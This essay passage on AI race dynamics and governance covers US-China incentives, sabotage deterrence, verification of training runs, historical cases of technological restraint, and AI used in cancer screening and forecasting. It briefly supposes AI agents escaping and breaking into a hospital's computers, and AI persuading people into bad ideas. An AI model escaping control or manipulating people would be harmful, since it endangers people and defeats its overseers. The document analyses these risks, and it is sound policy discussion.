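A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its own system has a 60% chance of working and its rival's has a 40% chance, going first seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The more it fears the catastrophe, the more this reduction matters. Americans who want to beat China because they expect China to be careless reason this way, and Chinese officials could reason the same way about OpenAI.

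One remedy Tan proposes is to share the benefits. In the example, a credible promise to give the rival one third of them would remove the incentive to go first. Another is to make whoever causes a catastrophe liable for it, but no court could easily collect the damages from the United States or China.

### The threat of sabotage

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, under which a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang propose a similar form of deterrence for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to gaining dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last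 resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by rushing to build superintelligence.

In Tan's example, a state certain that its rival would stop the project before deployment would expect to spend 10 and get nothing back, so it would do better not to start. The same is true for its rival. Roussel and colleagues list the proposal among the mechanisms that could lead both states to pause together.

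The main objection is that sabotage has to come before the harm, when the evidence is weakest. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but a state planning sabotage would have to judge from intelligence reports which training run was dangerous. If it waited too long, the developer might already have copied the model elsewhere. Striking too early or at the wrong target could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage would also encourage states to hide and scatter their data centres, which would make an agreement harder to check. The threat might work better as a penalty for breaking a clear agreement than as a substitute for one.

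### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the discussion. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical and include no limit on AI development.

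The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

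Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a change of tone for him, but he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and named no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

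The two countries have been more precise before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary used similar language, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but it has no text, so each side can interpret it differently. For example, it is unclear whether an officer can approve a whole operation or whether someone must approve every strike.

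On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Four days earlier, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current US-China relations allow. Trump and Xi will have another chance in December, when they are due to meet for the fourth time this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

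### What inspectors could check

Firmer promises would need verification. In the two-firm pacing model, hidden progress can break an agreement that both sides prefer. Governments keep more secrets than companies do.

A very large training run is hard to hide. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under an export licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, is the Nvidia H200. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. A run of 10²⁷ operations over 100 days would then need about 290,000 chips and roughly 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellites can find buildings, cooling equipment and power lines on this scale. Inspectors could compare the number of chips with manufacturers' sales records and use computer logs to check how many chips worked together and for how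 long.

These checks would miss a good deal. Chinese organisations have rented computing power in other countries, so inspectors would need access there too. China is also building its own chips, which do not appear in American sales records. A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, the same run would need about 36,000 chips and 50 megawatts after three years.

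Inspectors also cannot tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing. Thousands of AI agents designing the next model may use about as much power as the same system would use answering customers' questions. Satellites could not detect a new training method, and a thief could carry a stolen model on a few disks. To detect recursive self-improvement, a state would probably need the kind of access inside its rival's companies that METR has at Anthropic. But Trump has said he does not want to open American AI up to China.

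The two governments could start with a limit on the largest training runs, since they could check much of each other's compliance without seeing each other's models. Bessent also wanted the November talks to cover shared ways of testing advanced systems. Shared tests would reveal few commercial secrets and let each side judge the other's safety claims by a standard both had already accepted.

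## Have people held back from other technologies they could build?

Many people who doubt that companies or governments will hold AI back do so because they believe people eventually build whatever they can. If they are right, treaties and pacing agreements can only change when a dangerous system arrives and who builds it.

Taken literally, the belief that people will build any technology they can is false. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that probably nobody has ever built a machine for spraying filth into people's eyes, though engineers easily could. She thinks this is the right comparison for a superintelligence that would probably destroy its makers, because people have no economic incentive to build a machine that leaves them worse off. But the comparison only persuades people who already think the danger is that high.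 A developer who puts the risk at 5% sees a valuable product. It is therefore more useful to test the narrower claim that somebody will build a technology if it looks valuable to those who could build it.

### Counting what nobody built

Grace lists technologies that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. She guesses that these technologies have substantial economic value. Some of this caution did great harm. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

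*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of cases. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has also compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis.

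Both writers searched for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how common it is. If there were 200 tempting technologies, 160 cases would be most of them, but if there were 20,000, it would be less than 1%. Maas also includes projects that ended because of high costs or political infighting, which are weak evidence of caution. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries may explain it better.

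There is a bias in the other direction too. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but largely forget technologies that were never built. People may then assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, collecting cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This rules out useless inventions, but it still leaves out the cases where people went ahead anyway, which a fair comparison needs.

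### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus to genes from a common gut bacterium. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that bacteria carrying the virus's tumour genes might infect laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off putting the DNA into bacteria. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

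Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched the precautions to the experiment. The mildest level required only standard laboratory practice, while the strictest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. None of the proposed laws passed, but the NIH funded most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

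Within a few years, the NIH relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. *Scientific slop*, a critical account of self-regulation in genomics, says instead that competitive pressure led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. Both explanations may be partly right. Berg organised the conference and has a stake in its reputation, but he can point to hundreds of millions of later experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Asilomar therefore doesn't show whether scientists would keep holding back from work that remained dangerous and became very profitable.

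In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg argued that the Asilomar conference succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. He thought a similar conference on newer controversies, such as editing human embryos, would end in deadlock because of economic self-interest and conflicts over values.

### Editing human embryos

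A change to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. Scientists who wanted a voluntary ban on making babies from edited embryos modeled it on Asilomar, and *Trust in Science* notes that some of them had led the call for the 1970s moratorium. The ban failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

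He had hidden the work for more than two years. According to the official investigation described in *Making sense of it all*, he assembled a secret team in June 2016, forged ethics papers, recruited eight couples and had other people take blood tests in their place. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and China later tightened its criminal law. No one is publicly known to have repeated the experiment since.

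*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that 96 of the 106 countries in a 2020 survey had relevant laws or guidelines, though some were not legally binding. Holding back also required fairly little sacrifice. Many couples at risk of passing on a disease can test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose a healthy one. No laboratory or country would lose much by waiting, since edited children would take decades to grow up.

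Some companies now want to bring embryo editing into clinics despite the ban. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* quotes a biologist who had seen no sign of such interest in six years, until several companies appeared in 2025. One entrepreneur estimated that embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two partner organisations responded by calling for a ten-year global moratorium (ISCT, 2025).

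Cathy Tie, who runs the start-up Origin Genomics, hopes to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the American ban. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) follows a couple trying to have a child without an inherited cancer risk. IVF has given them only one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Restraint is hard on families like theirs, and the bioethicist R. Alta Charo fears that some will travel to countries with looser rules.

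### Chemicals with a substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted controls for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by half, and later amendments phased them out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined it.

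DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation but agreed in 1988 to stop making them. It could sell the substitutes instead, and a common rule kept competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. Once most countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of change in incentives for climate treaties.

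Cheating also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities took action.

### The plan to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a radical first version of the plan, in which a United Nations authority would own every uranium mine and run all dangerous nuclear activities. It would spread its plants among several countries so that none gained too much if the system collapsed. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, which removed the Soviet veto over punishment for violations and began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up anything important.

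Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the deal. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order and required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

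Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

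Later agreements were less ambitious and worked better. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. They could tolerate the inspections because checking a civilian plant reveals little about a country's military. Many also gave up less because they had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

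*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux's warning that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would have the same objection to an American proposal to freeze AI at today's level.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, a fairly easy decision because it had a large nuclear arsenal.

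The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had ended their own programme. If his account is right, distrust helped lead the Soviet Union to break the treaty even though the United States was keeping to it, as can happen in a stag hunt.

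Inspections would have been difficult, because factories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. The treaty has still helped to make biological weapons shameful, and no government openly claims to have any, but it could not stop a powerful state from making them and lying about it.

### Boeing and Airbus

Companies competing with each other can also skip safety precautions, even cheap ones. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 airliner in December 2010, and the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing responded quickly with the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design with larger engines. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

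Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the training proved necessary. It later admitted that two employees had deceived the US regulator about the planes' software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames the pressure to catch up with Airbus and says commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

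One disaster cannot prove that rule, since flying has become much safer during the decades Boeing and Airbus have competed. But the market forces that should protect safety were unusually strong in this case. Boeing had expert customers, a specialist regulator and a reputation to lose, yet it neglected precautions that would have cost far less than the more than $20 billion it lost from the crashes.

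### What went with lasting restraint

| Case | Gain from going ahead | Actors | How visible cheating was | Cost of restraint | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Faster research, little profit yet | Many laboratories, most US ones with the same funder | Fairly visible, since scientists publish | Months of delay, then extra precautions | Until the fear faded |
| Edited babies | Healthy children for some families, perhaps a large market | Laboratories and clinics worldwide | Easy to hide before a birth | Low for most families, high for a few | Mostly, with one known breach |
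| CFCs | Sales of a cheap, useful product | A few large producers, nearly 200 countries | Measurable in the air | Moderate, falling as substitutes improved | Yes, with some cheating |
| Baruch Plan | Military power | Two that mattered most | Hard to see inside the Soviet Union | Very high | It never began |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Protection from attack | Nearly 200 countries | Fairly visible with inspections | Low for protected allies, high for some others | Mostly |
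| Biological weapons | A secret weapon of uncertain use | More than 180 countries | Very easy to hide | Low for nuclear powers | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Keeping customers from Airbus | Two companies | Hidden from airlines and the regulator | Better design and pilot training | No |
| Frontier AI | Billions of dollars a month, perhaps military dominance | A few leading companies, two main states | Large training runs are visible, work inside companies is not | Small for some safeguards, large for delay | For weeks or months so far |

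The number of actors explains surprisingly little about whether restraint succeeded. In most race models, more competitors mean more danger, yet nearly 200 countries gave up CFCs, while two superpowers could not agree to give up nuclear weapons. Success depended more on whether someone had leverage over everyone involved. The NIH could withhold research money, and the Montreal Protocol's members could restrict trade. For frontier AI, the US government has some leverage over American developers and, through chip exports, over Chinese ones, but nobody has comparable leverage over the US government.

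Restraint lasted best where people gave up little by holding back or had a good substitute. Some AI safeguards, such as the newer classifiers, meet this condition because their alignment tax is low. A long delay does not meet it, because although customers can keep using last year's model, that doesn't help a developer whose rival is selling a better one.

Cheating was easiest to catch when it left physical evidence, such as gas in the atmosphere or a nuclear plant. With AI, a giant data centre is easy to find, but its use is hard to check. Zaidi and Dafoe expect controls on AI to be harder to verify than controls on nuclear weapons, and to disrupt more of the economy.

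Early action helped too. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research before an industry had formed around it, and the ban on edited babies held fairly well while few companies wanted to sell them. Maas adds that states found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI companies, by contrast, already earn billions from each generation of models, and thousands of people's careers depend on the next one. Insiders raised the alarm in both Berg's 1974 letter and the employees' letter of July 2026, but the employees have far more money at stake than the biologists did.

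### Is AI too valuable to hold back?

Countries do not always pursue a technology when the expected benefits are large. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises AI Impacts' research on geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet the countries with the most to gain have not pursued it. Climate scientists and activists have prevented much of the research, partly through a taboo. That taboo weakened quickly after one eminent scientist, Paul Crutzen, published a paper on geoengineering in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

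But few of the technologies people have held back from offered the prospect of both as much money and as much power as AI does. No company could charge the whole world for a cooler climate, for example. Korzekwa considers this difficulty in capturing value the main reason to doubt that people in his cases were resisting a strong temptation. He expects AI developers to capture value more easily, and Anthropic's revenue suggests he was right. AI's military value may also keep growing. Once a state can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

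People have wrongly called restraint hopeless before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The number stayed below ten, partly because governments took such warnings seriously and negotiated a treaty. Maas argues that the record of restraint is better than people at the time often expected. But sceptics were right about the Baruch Plan, and nobody has counted how often such predictions fail. The mistaken predictions are a reason to attempt an agreement on AI, but they do not make success likely.

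People have therefore held back for decades from building some technologies that looked valuable, though somebody may eventually build them. For AI, the extra year or two that Amodei wants may be enough. The biologists' moratorium lasted only months, but it still gave them time to write rules.

A few breaches could do much more harm with AI, though. He Jiankui's experiment endangered a few children and their descendants, and a tenth nuclear state would add to a danger that already exists. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, restraint that holds almost everywhere, as it has with nuclear weapons, might not prevent a catastrophe.

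## Would people put AI to good use if no one were racing?

Restraint alone would not make AI beneficial, because someone also has to build useful tools, pay for them and get them to the people who need them. This can fail even if no one is racing, since a proven tool may earn too little for anyone to supply it, and the people who control powerful AI may not want what is good for everyone else.

### Private and social value

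A company earns what its customers pay for a tool, while the tool's social value is what everybody gains from it. The two differ most when the people who gain are poor, can use the tool without paying, or have not been born yet.

Suppose a rain forecast costs $5 million a year to produce and send out, and is worth an average of $3 a year to each of 38 million farmers, for a total social value of $114 million. A company charging $1 a year might find only two million buyers, because many farmers are short of cash and one subscriber can tell a whole village. It would lose $3 million a year, so it would never start. The numbers are invented, but they show why markets undersupply public goods, which many people can use at once and are hard to withhold from those who don't pay. The same gap between social value and revenue weakens a developer's incentive to protect outsiders from harm. A government,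 a charity or a company that wants goodwill can pay for the forecast instead, but none of them has to.

### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared this routine with one in which AI software rated the risk in each image and marked any suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read the riskiest. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial, which Sjödin (2025) summarises in *AI-stöd vid Mammografi*, showed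 that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A cancer charity, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the government paid for the research.

Nobody seems to keep a full count of the programmes that use AI, but some started using it before the trial finished. The Swedish region of Värmland has used it since 2022, according to *AI frees up valuable time for radiologists in a Swedish healthcare region*, a page by its supplier, Sectra. A Stockholm hospital followed in 2023. Sjödin's list from May 2025 includes six Swedish regions that were going to introduce AI, but one of them is Värmland, which was already using it, so such lists are not very reliable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI transforms landscape in breast radiology* reports that the Copenhagen region uses AI routinely, that two of Denmark's four other regions were preparing to, and that Iceland and Australia had chosen suppliers. Spain's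 Valencian Community has also chosen one.

The full results, published in January 2026, have not led to a rush to adopt AI screening. New Zealand's government said in May that it had started work on bringing AI into its national programme, according to B2B News' *Govt embraces AI-assisted breast screening to catch cancers earlier* (2026). Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is running a trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and £10 million of public money. The trial was due to begin in April 2025, according to Qubit's *700 ezer nő részvételével indul a világ első nagy AI-rákszűrési programja* (2025), which relays a BBC report. But the first invitations went out in November 2026, and recruitment will take three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

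A 19-month delay in adopting AI for breast cancer screening might mean about 3,000 later diagnoses in Britain. The NHS invited 2.75 million women for screening in 2024/25 and about 70% came, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. In the Swedish trial, AI raised the number of cancers found from about five to six per 1,000 women. If British results were similar, AI would find about 1,900 more cancers a year at screening. This estimate is rough, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm and Britain screens women less often than Sweden does. There is also good reason to test the software locally, because *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that its accuracy varies between machines.

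Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, says in NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* that getting started is fairly easy, since a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems. In Norway, connecting the software has been a large part of the difficulty. Minutes from the country's public health institute, FHI's *Referat Faggruppe i radiologi Mammografiprogrammet* (2026), record that a supplier had offered its software free until the end of 2027, but the health regions still had to settle who would pay for the platform that runs it. A second trial was waiting for IT contractors.

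Money also affects whether AI gets used, even where the software works. An expert council advising Region Skåne (2024), in southern Sweden, approved the use of AI with one radiologist but warned that the usual reading by two radiologists already costs little per woman. American insurers do not pay separately for AI reading, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables*, and some clinics charge the woman instead.

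Adoption went fastest where AI solved a problem for the hospital. Vejborg (2026) reports that the Copenhagen region bought and installed its system in three months, mainly to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. Hospital managers deal with a shortage of radiologists every week, but finding a tumour a year earlier mainly helps the patient and may not save the hospital any money that year.

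### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center adopted AI much faster. Google DeepMind began sharing forecasts from its hurricane model with the center in June 2025. The center and its partners tested the tools before relying on them for any decision, and its forecasters began using them as guidance that season, according to an interview published by the National Weather Service. Google paid to develop the model but trained it on decades of weather and storm records, most of which public agencies had collected. Taxpayers also fund the forecasters who turn the model's output into warnings.

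Forecasters already compare many models, so they could add another without giving any up. Each storm also tests a forecast within days, whereas the Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. The model is cheap to run. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) notes that it produces forecasts far faster than traditional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere on some of the world's most expensive supercomputers.

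The gain in accuracy is large. In 2025, Google's model predicted storm tracks most accurately, followed by the center's official forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which Google DeepMind (2026) equates to about a decade of progress in meteorology. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it led again in 2026 in the Atlantic and the Pacific.

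A week before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, forecasting models predicted different paths for it. Google's model correctly predicted both its path and its Category 5 strength, according to Michigan Public (2025). The storm still killed dozens of people. An extra day's warning gives people more time to leave, but we can't know how many more people, if any, would have died with a worse forecast.

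Google has no obvious way to charge the people its model helps escape a hurricane, though it gets publicity and a convincing demonstration of its technology. These benefits are a fragile basis for a public service, because Google could stop giving the model away and the center would then depend on public or academic models.

### The monsoon

India has a real version of the invented forecast above. In 2025 its Ministry of Agriculture sent 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seedlings in a dry spell, and those who wait too long lose part of the season.

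The University of Chicago led a team that compared several AI models for the ministry. The team chose a blend of historical rainfall data, Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, according to Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*. Companies and public agencies had already paid for the expensive work behind these models and data, and the ministry had a way to reach farmers. Supply Chain Digital's *Can Google's AI Forecasts Improve Supply Chains for Farmers?* adds that NeuralGCM is open source, so the university could adapt it without negotiating a licence.

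The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the forecasts were accurate in an unusual year, when the rains paused partway through their advance across the country. The effect on harvests also depends on how many farmers trusted the forecasts and could act on them, and farmers without savings or irrigation have fewer choices. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that farmers who sow too early because of a wrong forecast may have to pay to sow again. The Chicago team is working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria on similar programmes, and plans to add 25 more countries by the end of 2027.

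Both kinds of forecast spread quickly because a public body already had the job of informing people free of charge, and someone gave it a model. Screening programmes, by contrast, had to buy the software, connect it to old systems and settle who was responsible for mistakes. But somebody acted in all three cases. When nobody funds a useful tool, there is no trial or launch to study, so these cases cannot show how often people fail to put AI to good use.

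### Would people aim at what is good?

Hospitals and weather services broadly agree that they want fewer deaths. People with far more powerful AI would face choices about which they agree much less, such as what kinds of mind to create or what to do with other planets. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill examine how well people would make such choices. They assume that humanity survives and ask how much of the future's possible value it would achieve.

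Their argument starts from a claim they defend in an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. One way to see this is to treat the value of a future as the product of many factors, such as how well people treat animals and digital minds. If there were ten factors and society got each one 80% right, it would achieve only 11% of the possible value (0.8¹⁰).

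Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people would come to want the right things. People would have to find out what is good and act on it, even if it differed from what they wanted before. Someone who fights poverty because they care about the poor may have no interest in learning that another cause matters more.

People agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. A person who values pleasure above all might then choose a life of unbroken bliss, which would horrify someone who values achievement. Past moral progress is not much more reassuring, because much of it came from oppressed groups who demanded better treatment. Chickens cannot do that, and neither could digital workers designed never to complain.

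Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and poor reasoning, but people might not ask them whether their basic values were wrong. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook.

Great wealth might make people more generous, since one person can enjoy only so much. But some people might want to own ever more, even whole galaxies, just for the sake of having them. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some billionaires plan to give much more later, so the yearly figure may understate their generosity, but it is little evidence that wealth makes most people altruistic.

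The two also make a more general argument. If there are objective moral truths, these may be so strange that people would not want to act on them, or even learn them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences count as the happiest.

**Could people with different aims bargain instead?** Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such bargaining the most likely route to a very good future. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by drafting contracts that nobody could break.

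Bargaining works less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose desires keep growing with their resources as among people in general. But if only one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up just 1% of this group, who would be the ones bidding for distant galaxies, and the altruists might not agree with each other.

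Threats are another problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture animals unless he pays her. Bob loses resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she follows through. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, even a few such cases could cancel out much of the good in the future.

Concentrated power blocks bargaining in a simpler way, because people with the right values cannot bargain if they have no power. Suppose one person in a hundred has those values:

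| People who share power | Chance that at least one has the right values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The table gives the chances if the powerful are a random sample of humanity. People who seize power probably care less than average about others, so the real chances may be worse. Spreading power widely is not enough either, because a majority could forbid what a minority values most.

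**Could a good future come about without anyone aiming at it?** Markets have made the world richer even though most people in them were looking after themselves, and the Copenhagen region may find more cancers early with a system it bought mainly to save radiologists' time. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such side benefits would be enough. Self-interested people have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they may create miserable lives that do, such as those of digital servants.

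In his summary of the essay, MacAskill writes that his best guess is that the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its possible value on average if humanity survives. He had earlier put it below 1%. The new estimate excludes futures with vast amounts of suffering, and nothing in the essay establishes the exact number.

### Objections to the argument

That omission is one of the main complaints in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*. A model whose factors run from zero to one cannot represent a future worse than nothing, yet people could easily create one, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife to other planets. Giving humanity more power would then make matters worse. The post also objects that the essay assumes people discover moral truths through reflection. It adds that moral trade matters only if some people, but not most, have the right values and those people hold considerable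 power, which is a rather special combination.

Others expect more agreement. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an earlier LessWrong post, argues that a Catholic and someone who values only pleasure might end up wanting much the same things if both knew all the facts and had long enough to think. Many moral disputes depend on facts, such as whether a particular god exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this but think some differences in values would survive perfect knowledge, though nobody can test either prediction today.

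In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader asks why people should aim at a tiny target that the essay expects them to miss, rather than make steady improvements. Moorhouse hopes that both approaches lead to similar actions, such as preventing a small group from taking control. He also points out that a future with a small fraction of the possible value could still be far better than the present. A world without poverty or disease might score only 5% to 10%, and most people would be delighted to live in it.

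Another participant in the discussion worries that AI will be worse at philosophy than at science, because developers can check a proof or a program but not a moral argument. AI could then make people more powerful without making them wiser, or talk them into bad ideas. A third participant replies that AI systems have been fairly good at philosophy so far.

### What the builders of AI say they want

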